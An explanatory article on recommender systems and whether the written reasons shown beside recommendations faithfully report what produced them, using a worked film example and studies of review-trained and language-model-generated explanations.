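# Written explanations of recommendations and automated decisions, and whether they are faithful

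## What a recommendation explanation claims, and how it can be wrong

A recommender system selects, from a large collection of films, songs, products or posts, the few items a person is most likely to want. Many of these systems now show a short reason beside each item, such as "because you watched" followed by a title. Systems that score people for credit or match clients with financial advisers increasingly provide written reasons too. These explanations can read well and contain only true facts, yet still misreport what produced the output.

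### How a recommender scores and ranks items

A recommender scores each candidate item for a given user and sorts the items by score. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) divides the ways of computing the score into two broad strategies, content-based and collaborative filtering.

Content-based filtering matches descriptions of items to descriptions of users. A film's profile might list its genre, actors and box-office takings, and a user's profile might hold answers to a questionnaire. Pandora, an internet radio service, used a catalogue in which trained analysts scored each song on hundreds of musical characteristics. Gathering this information is expensive, but it lets the system recommend a song nobody has played yet, and the inputs are already in words that a listener would understand.

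Collaborative filtering uses only records of who watched, bought or rated what, and ignores descriptions. One version finds people whose records resemble the user's and recommends what they liked. Another finds items that the same people tend to rate alike, and scores a candidate by the user's ratings of its "neighbours". In an example from Koren and colleagues, the neighbours of *Saving Private Ryan* might include war films, Spielberg films and Tom Hanks films, though the ratings carry none of those labels. The method is generally more accurate than content-based filtering, but it has little data on new users or items.

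Latent factor models are a form of collaborative filtering that compresses the behaviour records. Each item gets a list of numbers *q* and each user a list *p* of the same length, typically 20 to 100 entries. The predicted rating is their dot product, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Training adjusts the numbers until they reproduce the known ratings well. Some of the resulting factors line up with something familiar, such as comedy against drama, but Koren and colleagues call others "completely uninterpretable". Practical versions also add terms that don't depend on the match between user and item. If the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* runs 0.5 above average, and a user named Joe rates 0.3 below average, the first estimate of Joe's rating for *Titanic* is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9. An explanation that credited this estimate to Joe's taste for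 romance would be false, because no part of the calculation depends on what kind of film he likes.

Commercial systems chain several such models together. *TGR* (2026), a paper on industrial recommendation, reports that the standard design for about a decade has been a cascade of retrieval, pre-ranking, ranking and reranking, with separately trained models at the major stages. At YouTube, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, the first stage cuts billions of videos to hundreds or thousands before another model scores them. Even an accurate explanation of the scoring stage therefore covers only part of how a recommendation was made, because the videos discarded earlier never reached that stage.

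A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment, so it can write fluent prose on request. Companies have begun to use such models for the ranking itself. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Netflix that takes a member's viewing history as text and scores the whole catalogue. It achieved statistically significant gains in a large randomised comparison with the existing ranker, which uses thousands of hand-designed features. The scores come from a ranking component added to the language model, and the system writes no text when it ranks. The paper mentions written explanations only as a possible later use. If Netflix asked the same network to explain a ranking, the explanation would come from next-word prediction and the ranking from the added component, so the two could still disagree.

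### Ana's recommendation

To illustrate the possible errors, suppose Ana has watched *Casino Royale*, *Mission: Impossible*, *Amélie* and *Ratatouille*. The system has learned a similarity for each pair of films, using only data on who watched what. It scores each of two candidate films by adding up that film's similarities to the four Ana has watched.

| Film Ana has watched | Similarity to *The Bourne Identity* | Similarity to *Midnight in Paris* | Difference |
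|---|---|---|---|
| *Casino Royale* | 0.50 | 0.05 | +0.45 |
| *Mission: Impossible* | 0.30 | 0.05 | +0.25 |
| *Amélie* | 0.15 | 0.35 | −0.20 |
| *Ratatouille* | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| Score | 1.00 | 0.70 | +0.30 |

*The Bourne Identity* wins, and Ana sees it at the top of her screen.

The numbers are made up, but the form of the model is real. Steck (2019), in *Embarrassingly Shallow Autoencoders for Sparse Data*, defined a recommender that scores each candidate with exactly this kind of sum. The model is trained to reproduce each user's record from the items in it. Each item's weight on itself is fixed at zero, because otherwise the model could copy its input. Although it has no hidden layers, it ranked items more accurately than several deep networks on most of the public datasets in the comparison. Mallea, Nebot and Mugica (2026), in *Alternatives to Shallow Autoencoders for Collaborative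 Filtering*, still used it as the baseline to beat, and outperformed it by adding similarities between users.

The learned weights in Steck's model come from inverting the table of how often each pair of items occurs together. Roughly, each weight reflects the link between two films after allowing for all the others. So although a sum like Ana's is fully readable, describing its weights as "people who watched this also watched that" would oversimplify them.

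### Necessary and sufficient factors

Researchers usually test what made a system choose an item, such as *The Bourne Identity* for Ana, by changing the input and running the system again. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) states the two standard tests. A factor is necessary if changing it would change the output. It is sufficient if keeping it while removing the other changeable information would preserve the output. For Ana, the factors are the films in her history, and removing one means deleting it from the sum without changing the learned similarities.

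Without *Casino Royale* in Ana's history, *The Bourne Identity* scores 0.50 and *Midnight in Paris* scores 0.65. The recommendation changes, so *Casino Royale* is necessary. Without *Mission: Impossible*, *The Bourne Identity* still leads by 0.70 to 0.65, so *Mission: Impossible* is not necessary. It is sufficient, though, because *The Bourne Identity* would lead by 0.30 to 0.05 if *Mission: Impossible* were the only film in her history. *Casino Royale* is also sufficient, since on its own it would put *The Bourne Identity* ahead by 0.50 to 0.05. *Amélie* is neither necessary nor sufficient. Without it, *The Bourne Identity* leads by 0.85 to 0.35, and with *Amélie* alone, *Midnight in Paris* leads by 0.35 to 0.15. *Ratatouille* is neither, for the same reasons.

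The last column of the table gives the general rule for this model. A film is necessary when its difference exceeds the winner's lead, here 0.30, and sufficient when its difference is positive. Suppose Ana had also watched a fifth film with the same two similarities as *Casino Royale*. The lead would grow to 0.75, and deleting either film alone would no longer change the recommendation. *Casino Royale* would therefore stop being necessary, even though its own contribution had not changed.

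Ghazimatin and Saha Roy (2019), in *PRINCE*, get round this by looking for the smallest set of the user's own actions whose removal replaces the recommended item with a different one. This is a counterfactual explanation, meaning that it identifies a minimal change to the input that would have changed the output. For Ana's original history, the set is *Casino Royale* alone, but with the fifth film added it would need two members. *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2022) uses deletion to grade explanations that other methods have produced. Each explanation is a subset of the user's history, and it scores higher the more likely its removal is to push the recommended item out of first place.

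In trained recommenders, too, an aspect can be sufficient for a recommendation without being necessary. Tan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation*, tested an earlier method that names the one aspect of an item, such as price or service, on which the user's interests and the item's strengths match best. On Yelp reviews, the named aspect was usually sufficient, since keeping only that aspect left the item in the user's top five 97% of the time. But it was seldom necessary, since setting it to zero for every item removed the recommended item from the top five only 18% of the time.

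The same paper gives an example in which the largest part of a score is the wrong reason to give for a recommendation. A phone's score is the sum, over three aspects, of how much the user cares about the aspect times how well the phone does on it. The recommended phone gets 18 for the screen, 15 for the battery and 9 for the price, 42 in all. The screen contributes most, but it is the worst screen of all the phones on offer. The battery keeps this phone in first place, since lowering its battery rating from 3 to 2.1 is enough to reverse the recommendation. A feature attribution, which is a number for each input measuring its contribution to an output, can therefore be arithmetically right and still mislead a reader about what decided the choice.

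This stems from an ambiguity in the word "why". *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) follows a philosophical tradition in which an explanation always compares a fact with a "foil", something that might have happened instead. In the paper's example, a loan applicant probably cares less about why her credit score has its exact value than about why it is below some threshold, say 700. For Ana, *Amélie* added 0.15 to the score of *The Bourne Identity*, so it helps explain why that score was 1.00. But it added 0.35 to the score of *Midnight in Paris*, so it made Ana less likely to see *The Bourne Identity* instead of *Midnight in Paris*. Since a recommendation is a ranking, the question that matters is normally why one film ranked above another, and the answer depends on which films were competing. If *Midnight in Paris* had been missing from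 the catalogue and no other film could reach 0.50, *Casino Royale* would not have been necessary either.

These verdicts are all yes or no because Ana's recommender is deterministic. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so Pawar and colleagues run each altered input three times and report rates. The necessity score is the share of valid runs in which the output changed, and the sufficiency score is the share in which it stayed the same.

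### Four qualities of an explanation

Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025), in *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*, distinguish two ways an explanation can be inaccurate. It can make false statements, which is a failure of factuality, or it can fail to match the process it describes, which is a failure of faithfulness. They call the combination of factuality and faithfulness "broad truthfulness", and they call an explanation "misleading" only if it lacks broad truthfulness and also persuades. Below, an explanation is factual if its statements about the item are true, whatever drove the output, and faithful if it correctly reports what drove the output.

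Consider three sentences that might appear under *The Bourne Identity* on Ana's screen.

The explanation "Because you watched *Casino Royale*" is faithful. Ana watched the film, the system used that fact, and it would have recommended something else if she hadn't watched it.

"Because you like spy thrillers" gives the wrong cause, but it is harder to fault, and most people would probably accept it because *The Bourne Identity* is a spy thriller and Ana has watched two others. The model uses similarities learned from viewing records, not genres. A shared taste for spies may well be why the same people watched these films, but that is a fact about the audience. The explanation describes a content-based recommender, and Ana's is collaborative. Maes and colleagues give a nearly identical case, also with *The Bourne Identity*, as their example of an unfaithful explanation. Their corrected version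 still mentions spies when describing the James Bond and *Mission: Impossible* films, but attributes the recommendation to other users who liked those films. The difference matters when someone acts on the explanation. If Ana is tired of spy films, she may look for a genre setting to switch off, but this system has none. Deleting *Casino Royale* from her history would work at once.

"Because it is set in Paris, like *Amélie*" is a worse explanation. It is factual, since much of *The Bourne Identity* takes place in Paris, and it looks personal because it refers to a film Ana chose. But the model doesn't include where films are set, and *Amélie* raised the score of *Midnight in Paris* more than that of *The Bourne Identity*, cutting the latter's lead from 0.50 to 0.30. The explanation therefore credits the recommendation to a film that counted against it. If it named *Casino Royale* instead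 of *Amélie*, it would also be factually wrong, because *Casino Royale* does not take place in Paris. Maes and colleagues use almost this sentence to illustrate a factual error. A fact-checker would catch that error but would miss the false credit given to *Amélie*.

The Paris sentence has another merit that neither of the two terms covers. Ana has watched two films set in Paris and may well enjoy a third. An explanation is preference-consistent if it cites features that the user is known or estimated to care about. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (Wang, 2026) gives a counterexample in which a user who watches warm, light-hearted films is recommended a prison drama. The drama's themes of hope might suit this user, but the explanation praises its realistic portrayal of suffering, which the film does contain but the user has always avoided. Under Wang's formal definition, an explanation is inconsistent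 if it promotes even one feature that is absent from the user's past preferences and falls below a threshold on the user's underlying taste. Nobody can observe underlying taste, so any measured rate of this failure depends on an estimate of it.

Wang would extend the word "faithfulness" to cover agreement with the user's preferences. That seems a mistake, because the two can conflict. Ana may have watched *Casino Royale* to please her brother and disliked it. If a model records only whether she watched a film, the explanation "because you watched *Casino Royale*" would be faithful even though she disliked the film. Tan and colleagues found signs of such a conflict in real data. They score explanations against the user's own reviews and, separately, against the recommender's behaviour, using measures of necessity and sufficiency. When they restricted their method to aspects the user had mentioned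 before, single-aspect explanations agreed better with the reviews on all five datasets, but the combined score for necessity and sufficiency fell on three. When explanations could name several aspects, the combined score fell on all five.

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is factual or faithful. Plausibility depends on how people respond, so inspecting the recommender cannot establish it. It is also the property a language model supplies most easily. Maes and colleagues point out that such models readily produce coherent, confident accounts that are wrong. All three of Ana's sentences are short, specific and easy to believe, and nothing on her screen would help her tell them apart.

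Much of the difficulty comes from the word "because". "*The Bourne Identity* is a spy thriller, like two films you have watched" gives Ana a reason to try the film without claiming how the system chose it. This is a justification, and it can be factual and preference-consistent without raising the question of faithfulness, though users may not notice that "because" is missing. Maes and colleagues use "justification" more broadly, for any explanation built from the output without access to the recommender's workings, and they want such explanations to make their approximations clear.

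A faithful explanation need not be complete. Maes and colleagues allow it to leave out what is not essential, and "because you watched *Casino Royale*" leaves out three films, eight similarities and the viewing records of everyone else on the service. They also say that an explanation of one recommendation should not imply a rule for the whole system, so the same sentence would be wrong if it suggested that Bond films determine everything Ana is shown. Their definition does not specify which information is essential. "Because you watched *Mission: Impossible*" is accurate if Ana takes it to mean that this film was enough to produce the recommendation of *The Bourne Identity*, but false if she takes it to mean that she would otherwise have been shown something else. Everyday English permits both readings, and the disagreements over how to test faithfulness start from this ambiguity.

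Researchers and companies have taken five main approaches to deciding what an explanation should be and how to produce it. The first is to judge an explanation by how useful it is to the reader, and this approach has often relied on text generators trained to imitate customer reviews. The second is to tie each statement to recorded facts about the item and the user. The third is to analyse the trained recommender and then have a language model put the result into words. The fourth is to build the recommender so that people can directly read the evidence it uses. The fifth is to have the language model that made the recommendation also write the explanation.

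## The view that an explanation should serve the user

Under the first approach, an explanation is good if it helps its reader. Facts about a recommended film and the user's own tastes help the user decide whether to watch it. Similarly, booksellers tell customers what a novel is like but seldom mention why they thought of it, and customers don't feel deceived.

This view is easiest to defend for latent factor models. A complete account of one score would be two long lists of numbers, which few users would read and which wouldn't help them choose a film. Even a short, faithful explanation may not help much. If Ana disliked *Casino Royale*, "because you watched *Casino Royale*" barely helps her judge whether she will enjoy *The Bourne Identity*. "A fast spy thriller about a man who has lost his memory" is more useful, although the recommender has no data on plots. Even if the recommendation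 were a mistake, a user who dislikes chases would know from this description to skip the film, which she couldn't learn from an account of other people's viewing records.

In *Tagsplanations*, Vig, Sen and Riedl (2009) distinguished descriptions, which report the mechanism that produced a recommendation, from justifications, which need not follow the algorithm. They preferred justifications because some algorithms are too complicated to convey, because a company may want to keep its methods secret, and because justifications give designers more freedom. Secrecy, at least, benefits the company more than the reader.

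Their own system explained film recommendations through tags, the short labels that users attach to films. It estimated how well each tag described the film and how much the user liked that tag. For *The Bourne Identity*, it might show the tag "espionage" with a high relevance score, beside an estimate of how much Ana enjoys films with that tag. The relevance estimate helps make the explanation factual, and the preference estimate helps make it preference-consistent. Neither makes it faithful, because the method works the same way whether or not the recommender uses tags.

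### Seven aims that can conflict

"Serving the user" can mean several things. Tintarev and Masthoff (2012), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, list seven aims an explanation can have. The right-hand column applies each to Ana.

| Aim | Definition | What success would mean for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explain how the system works | She learns that it compares viewing records |
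| Scrutability | Let users tell the system it is wrong | She sees that she can remove *Casino Royale* |
| Trust | Increase confidence in the system | She relies on its suggestions more |
| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | She watches the film if she would enjoy it, and otherwise skips it |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | She watches the film |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | She spends less time choosing |
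| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more enjoyable to use | She likes using the service more |

Of the aims an explanation can have, only transparency requires an account of the algorithm. Tintarev and Masthoff point out that "It is a funny comedy" could be an effective explanation for a film chosen by collaborative filtering. They also warn that serving one aim can undermine another. Showing people how a system works may lower their trust if they think little of the method. Persuasive and effective explanations both lead a user to watch a film she would like, but if she would hate it, the persuasive one still gets her to watch and the effective one gets her to skip it. A designer who reports that an explanation "works" therefore needs to say which aim it serves.

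### Persuading people and informing them

An early and influential experiment measured how persuasive explanations were. In *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000) asked 78 users of MovieLens, a film-rating site run by the University of Minnesota, to imagine they were thinking of going to the cinema on a free evening. Each person saw 21 recommendations, each with a different explanation display, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to go.

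A simple bar chart scored highest, with a mean of 5.25. It showed how people with similar tastes had rated the film, with the ratings grouped into good, neutral and bad. A statement of how often MovieLens had correctly predicted the user's ratings came second. Displays with no supporting data scored about 4.5. A detailed description of the recommendation process scored hardly any better, and an elaborate graph of the neighbours' ratings and their similarity to the user scored slightly worse. This supports the view that most people don't want an account of the algorithm. But nobody in the experiment went to see a film because of these displays, so the scores can't show whether the bar chart would have led people to films they liked.

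Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, objected that an explanation should help people judge an item accurately, and they proposed a way to test this:

1. The user rates the item after seeing only the explanation.
2. The user tries the item.
3. The user rates it again.

If an explanation is informative, the rating a user gives after reading it should be close to the rating they give after trying the item. Bilgic and Mooney tested this with book recommendations, and had participants read about each book online instead of reading the book itself. They compared three explanations. The first was a bar chart of similar readers' ratings, modelled on the display that had done best in the MovieLens comparison. The second showed keywords that linked the book to the user's profile, and the third listed the books the user had rated that most influenced the recommendation. With the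 bar chart, people initially overrated the books by about three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale, and their first ratings had essentially no correlation with their second ones. With each of the other two explanations, people did not overrate the books on average, and their two ratings had a modest positive correlation.

A persuasive explanation can fail this test because persuasion pushes ratings up whether or not the item deserves it. Suppose a chart leads a reader to give each of four recommended books a 4, and after trying them the reader gives them 5, 4, 2 and 1. The chart made all four attractive but didn't help the reader tell the good ones from the bad. This is likely with a neighbour-based recommender, because it selects books that the neighbours rated highly, so nearly every chart looks favourable. An average error of zero isn't enough either. If the later ratings had been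 5, 5, 3 and 3, the overestimates and underestimates would have cancelled out, but the chart still wouldn't have helped the reader choose between the books. For this reason, Bilgic and Mooney also looked at the correlation, and Tintarev and Masthoff add the average size of the change, ignoring its direction.

Tintarev and Masthoff used the same test to study a less obvious conflict, between effectiveness and satisfaction. In one experiment, 47 people each judged four digital cameras. One group read three facts about each camera, chosen to match the features each person had called most important. Another group always read the price, brand and type of camera. Everyone rated each camera from 1 to 7, read Amazon reviews of it as a substitute for trying it, and rated it again. People liked the tailored explanations better, rating them 3.27 out of 7 on average, against 2.38 for the fixed ones.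 But the tailored explanations were less effective, because camera ratings moved by 1.88 points on average after them and by 1.14 after the fixed ones.

This result calls for caution. People who read the fixed facts declined to give a first rating 16.7% of the time, compared with 1.6% for the tailored facts, and the averages leave those cases out. The reviews were also overwhelmingly favourable, which made them a slanted substitute for owning the camera. Two similar experiments with films found differences in effectiveness in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant. Still, the camera result gives reason not to assume that the explanation people prefer is the one that informs them best.

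The camera experiment also complicates the earlier finding about bar charts. Tintarev and Masthoff expected a chart of customer ratings to make a third group overrate the cameras, but the group's first ratings were 0.77 points lower than their second ones. Some participants distrusted charts with few ratings or no bad ones, and one wrote that "everybody cannot possibly rate this good". This chart covered all reviewers, while the earlier one covered people with similar tastes, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. They do suggest that a display's persuasiveness depends on how suspicious its readers are.

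### Asking a language model for a justification

Language models have made justifications easy to produce. *On Explaining Recommendations with Large Language Models* (Said, 2024) reviewed the first two years of research after the launch of ChatGPT and found only six papers that used such models to write explanations. The explanations tended to justify an item from the user's point of view, without analysing the algorithm.

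The basic method is to put information about the user and the item into a prompt and ask a language model for a few sentences of explanation. *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Oshchepkov and Tommasel, 2026) compared four versions of this method on music and film data. The simplest prompt gave the model the recommended item and one sentence about the type of recommender. The second added the user's age, gender, location or occupation, favourite artists or genres, and recent activity. The third supplied the same information but told the model to analyse the user's preferences before writing. The last asked it to write as a critic with a personalised newsletter.

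None of these prompts contained the calculation behind the recommendation. For a latent factor model, the prompt mentioned latent preference patterns in general terms, without the factors or the scores. The language model could therefore describe a plausible link between the user's history and the item, but it could not check whether that link had influenced the ranking.

The consequences are clearest for one of the study's three recommenders, which recommended whatever was most popular. Its fixed template mentioned the item's broad appeal, which was the true basis of the choice. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, graded the explanations from 1 to 5, and on the music data it gave the template an average of 1.01 for transparency. Explanations that the same model had written from the user's history scored between 3.40 and 3.71, although the history had played no part in the choice. The grader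 saw the user's profile, the item and the explanation, but no record of the recommender's calculation, so it could reward an explanation for fitting the user but could not check it against how the item was chosen. Across all four qualities graded, history-based explanations of popular items scored almost as well as those of personalised recommendations. Oshchepkov and Tommasel recognise the danger that such explanations will persuade people that the system matched an item to them when it did not.

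Since the model was mostly grading its own writing, these grades are weak evidence of what people would think. Said's review describes several studies with human participants. In a study of 97 people, participants preferred explanations from a language model to more conventional ones. In another, 94 people judged film recommendations and did not find personalised explanations significantly more effective or persuasive than generic ones, except when the recommendations were random. If that exception holds up, personalised explanations make the most difference when the item was not chosen to suit the person.

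### Written reasons on YouTube Music

The largest test of this approach so far was on YouTube Music, where a shelf on the home page suggests music the user hasn't heard. *Explainable Recommendations at Scale* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Google's Gemini model writes the reasons in advance, because generating them while the user waits would be too slow and expensive.

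When an eligible user opens the home page, the system requests a "discovery profile". Gemini reads the user's full listening history, divides it into groups of similar music, proposes unfamiliar artists for each group, and writes a reason for each proposal. The system then looks up every artist in a database of real entities to remove invented musicians, such as "Gavin DeBardeleben". Other filters exclude artists the user has already played and reasons that violate YouTube's policies. The system stores what remains and retrieves it on later visits. This added only 0.3% to the average response time.

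During development, a second Gemini model graded the groups and the proposed artists, and its criticisms helped the team improve the prompt. This process exposed fabricated reasons, among other faults. The automatic filters that follow check whether an artist exists and whether the text is acceptable, but not whether statements about the artist's music are true.

Liu and colleagues compared the system with the existing shelf in a two-week experiment. The existing shelf already had templated explanations, such as "For Fans of" followed by an artist the user knew. With the new system, engagement with the shelf rose by 22.43% (95% confidence interval 16.93% to 27.93%). A separate measure of discovery, which the paper labels "retention", rose by 8.07% (interval 0.90% to 15.24%).

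The new system changed both the artists and the explanations, so the team also removed each part separately. When they removed only the written reasons and left the candidate songs and the visual design unchanged, engagement fell by nearly as much as when they removed the whole system. Removing only the new source of artists had no clear effect on engagement. The discovery measure fell in both cases, but by less than when they removed the whole system. This is good evidence that written reasons can change what people play, and that most of the gain in engagement came from them.

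It is less clear how well the sentences describe the system. Gemini wrote each reason while choosing an artist, so the reason has at least some connection to the selection of songs that entered the shelf through that choice. But the system attached the same reasons to songs that older models had retrieved independently, whenever the artist also appeared in the user's profile. A separate model, which predicted clicks, listening time and other behaviour, then ranked the songs. The old templates were more closely linked to one part of the process, because a song could reach the old shelf only if its similarity to a familiar artist or song passed a threshold, and the template named that artist or song. Engagement on YouTube Music rose after the company replaced these explanations, which reported a real condition of selection, with ones that might not.

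### Reasons that refer to past viewing

*Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2026) reports an experiment that helps to show which feature of a written explanation affects people. The 759 participants, all from the United States, picked films they had seen from a list of ten popular titles and received recommendations for films they had not seen. One group saw no explanation, another saw a generic explanation that discussed only the recommended film, and the third saw a "contextualised" explanation that connected the film to those the participant had watched. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, wrote both kinds of explanation in at most 100 words each. For the contextualised kind, the prompt included the participant's viewing history and an instruction to "highlight how it directly appeals" to that history.

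Participants then rated their willingness to watch each film from 1 to 7. The mean was 4.85 with a contextualised explanation, 4.61 with none and 4.36 with a generic one. All three differences were significant in direct comparisons. In a regression that accounted for repeated ratings by the same person and for characteristics such as age, the advantage of contextualised explanations over none remained, at 0.28 points, but the disadvantage of generic ones was no longer significant. A smaller replication with 140 participants and another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found differences in the same direction, but they were not significant. References to the user's past therefore seem to increase interest modestly.

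Contextualised explanations also raised the average score for three statements about understanding, trust and the ability to give feedback, from 4.94 with no explanation to 5.38. One statement was that the text helped the participant understand what the recommendation was based on. Agreement with it shows that people felt informed, but Feng and colleagues did not test whether the model had chosen the film for the reason it gave. The high score without any explanation suggests that the answers partly reflected how much participants liked the film or the system in general, and interviews confirmed that many had judged the film and the text together.

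Feng and colleagues also note that the language model tended to treat a film in someone's history as one that person liked, although participants had said only that they had seen it. An explanation could therefore attribute a taste to someone who had disliked the film.

### What engagement and intention leave untested

Willingness to watch measures persuasiveness, so a useful explanation can score badly on it. One man whom Feng and colleagues interviewed had no interest in the films he was offered, but added, "Felt like I understood the movies weren't for me." The explanations had worked by the standard of effectiveness. For the same reason, the low score for generic explanations could mean that they were dull or that they gave people enough information to rule out films they would not have enjoyed. Asking participants to rate the films again after watching them would have distinguished these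 possibilities.

The YouTube Music experiment comes somewhat closer to testing effectiveness, because people actually heard the songs. A listener who dislikes a song can stop it, and one who feels misled may ignore the shelf next time. The gain in the discovery measure is therefore mildly encouraging, although its confidence interval is wide and the paper does not define the measure precisely. But the experiment lasted only two weeks, which may be too short for people to learn that appealing reasons are a poor guide. The team also did not compare what listeners expected with how much they enjoyed the music.

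Neither experiment tested whether the reasons had to be true. The YouTube Music experiment compared written reasons with short templates, so invented reasons that were equally attractive might have raised engagement just as much. Testing this would require showing some users reasons known to be false, as researchers have done in separate experiments on whether people notice the falsehood.

The argument from usefulness is also weaker when the reader needs to change what the system does. If Ana wants fewer films like *The Bourne Identity*, a lively description of it won't tell her which film to delete from her history. A bookseller's customer can decline a recommended book, but someone refused a loan can't decline the decision. It would help that person to know which facts led to the refusal, so an explanation has to be faithful to be useful to them. The law may also entitle them to the actual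 reasons, whether or not those are useful.

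## Learning explanations from customer reviews

Before language models could write a usable justification on request, researchers who wanted fluent explanations had to train a text generator on examples. Nobody had a large collection of recommendations paired with good explanations, but shops and travel sites had millions of reviews, each linked to a customer, an item and a star rating. From 2017 to about 2024, a popular approach was to train a model to predict what a particular customer would write about a particular item, and to present the prediction as the explanation.

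There is a good case for learning explanations from reviews. Reviews are plentiful. The largest of the four datasets that Li, Wang and colleagues (2017) used in *Neural Rating Regression with Abstractive Tips Generation for Recommendation* held 8.9 million book reviews. They describe reviews as texts in which people explain why they like or dislike an item after using it, and point out that these texts contain details about preferences that star ratings lack. Reviews are also personal, since one hotel guest writes about the pool and another about the breakfast. If a model could predict what Ana would write about *The Bourne Identity* after watching it, the prediction would be an excellent guide to whether she should watch it. It would do very well on Bilgic and Mooney's test, which compares people's opinions of an item before and after they try it.

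### Recurrent networks: Att2Seq and NRT

Att2Seq ("attribute to sequence") was an early model of this kind. Dong, Huang and colleagues built it to generate reviews for uses such as promoting books and helping customers draft their own comments (*Learning to Generate Product Reviews from Attributes*, 2017). They also suggested that it could make recommendations easier to interpret, and later researchers used it to generate explanations.

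Att2Seq writes a book review from a user's identifier, a book's identifier and a star rating. It converts each input into a list of 64 numbers and combines the lists into the starting state of a recurrent network, which writes the review one word at a time and updates its state after each word. At every step the network can weight the three inputs differently, so the rating tends to count most for words such as "loved". Dong and colleagues trained the model on Amazon book reviews, adjusting it to make the real reviews as probable as possible given their three inputs. They left out reviews longer than 60 words because those mostly retold the plot.

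The rating controlled the tone of the text the model generated. For the same user and book, a rating of 1 produced a complaint about "a very boring book", while a rating of 5 produced praise for the characters and the story line. The model could therefore supply reasons for either rating.

A recommender doesn't have the user's rating in advance, so Li, Wang and colleagues designed their model, NRT, to predict it. NRT passes the user's and the item's lists of numbers through a network that outputs a rating, such as 4.321. It drops the decimals and includes the result, 4, in the starting state of a recurrent network, which writes a "tip" of about ten words in a tone that matches the rating. In one case NRT predicted 2.25 stars and wrote "Not as good as i expected."

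Training minimised the combined error in predicting the rating, the tip and the words of the full review. For books, NRT's predicted ratings were off by 0.667 stars on average, compared with 0.686 for the best method that used ratings alone. The improvement may come from information about preferences in the reviews, but the two methods also differed in other ways.

### PETER's three training goals

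PETER replaced the recurrent network with a Transformer, the design behind modern language models, in which each position in a sequence can draw directly on earlier positions. In *Personalized Transformer for Explainable Recommendation*, Li, Zhang and Chen (2021) gave it a sequence made up of the user's identifier, the item's identifier and the words of the explanation, in that order. They trained the model, which had only two layers, from scratch on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, film and television reviews from Amazon, and restaurant reviews from Yelp. The target for each user and item was a sentence of about 13 words from the user's review of that item, chosen because it mentioned a feature such as "bedroom".

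An ordinary Transformer failed at this task. Any one identifier appears far less often than common words do, so the model largely ignored the identifiers and wrote the same sentence for everyone. Li and colleagues fixed this by adding a training goal that forces the model to connect identifiers with words. PETER's loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible, therefore has three terms:

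Total loss = 1.0 × text loss + 1.0 × context loss + 0.1 × rating loss

| Term | Value for one review |
|---|---|
| Text loss | Average over the words of −log P(this word, given the user, the item and all earlier words) |
| Context loss | Average over the words of −log P(this word, given only the user and the item) |
| Rating loss | (actual rating − predicted rating)² |

Training averages each term over all the reviews.

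The text loss is the usual loss for a language model, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to each word the customer wrote next. The context loss uses the same words but ignores their order. Since the model must predict them without seeing earlier words, it can do well only by learning which words go with which users and items. The rating loss trains the model as a recommender.

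Suppose Ana's review is "great chases" with five stars. PETER gives the two words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 when it predicts them in order, and 0.2 and 0.05 when it predicts them from the identifiers alone. With natural logarithms, the text loss is 1.50 and the context loss is 2.30. If the model predicts 4.2 stars, the rating loss is 0.8² = 0.64, which contributes 0.06 after weighting. The total loss is 3.86. Training would reduce it by making "great" and "chases" more probable for Ana and this film, and by moving the predicted rating closer to five.

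The context term worked as intended. When Li and colleagues removed it in tests on the TripAdvisor data, the share of distinct sentences fell from 8% to 1%.

### Pretrained language models: PEPLER and XRec

Li, Zhang and Chen (2022), in *Personalized Prompt Learning for Explainable Recommendation*, started from GPT-2, a language model pretrained on 40 gigabytes of text, whereas PETER had to learn English from reviews alone. Their model, PEPLER, puts two lists of numbers, one for the user and one for the item, where a written prompt would normally go. These lists start out random while GPT-2 is already trained, so training first adjusts only the lists, then adjusts the lists and GPT-2 together.

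Li and colleagues also tried a prompt made of ordinary words, such as "gym, breakfast, bathroom, subway", taken from features linked to the user and the hotel. People can read this prompt, but the resulting text resembled the real reviews less closely. They suggest that a few features don't identify a user as precisely as an ID does.

*XRec* (Ma, Ren and Huang, 2024) connects a larger language model, LLaMA2-7B, to a separate recommender, LightGCN. LightGCN treats past behaviour as a network linking users to items. It computes a list of 64 numbers for each user and item by repeatedly averaging over their neighbours in the network, and scores an item for a user by the dot product of their lists. A small adapter converts these lists into a form the language model can use. The system inserts the converted lists into the prompt and again into every layer of the language model, so that they still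 have an influence when the prompt is long. The prompt also contains the item's name and short written profiles of the user and the item. Training adjusts only the adapter.

Ma and colleagues had GPT-3.5 turn each review into a statement of at most 50 words on why the user would enjoy the item. They used these statements as targets because raw reviews are subjective and often leave the customer's reasons implicit. In their published example, a Yelp customer praises the food and drinks on a date night but says the service was slow at first. GPT-3.5's version reads more like an explanation, but it omits the slow service, a warning that could have helped the next customer, and adds a "cozy atmosphere" that the review never mentions.

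### Why this training cannot secure faithfulness

All five models learn to produce text that resembles a review or a rewritten review. In PETER's loss, one term compares the predicted rating with the actual rating, and the other two compare the predicted words with the customer's words. No term compares the predicted words with whatever produced the predicted rating.

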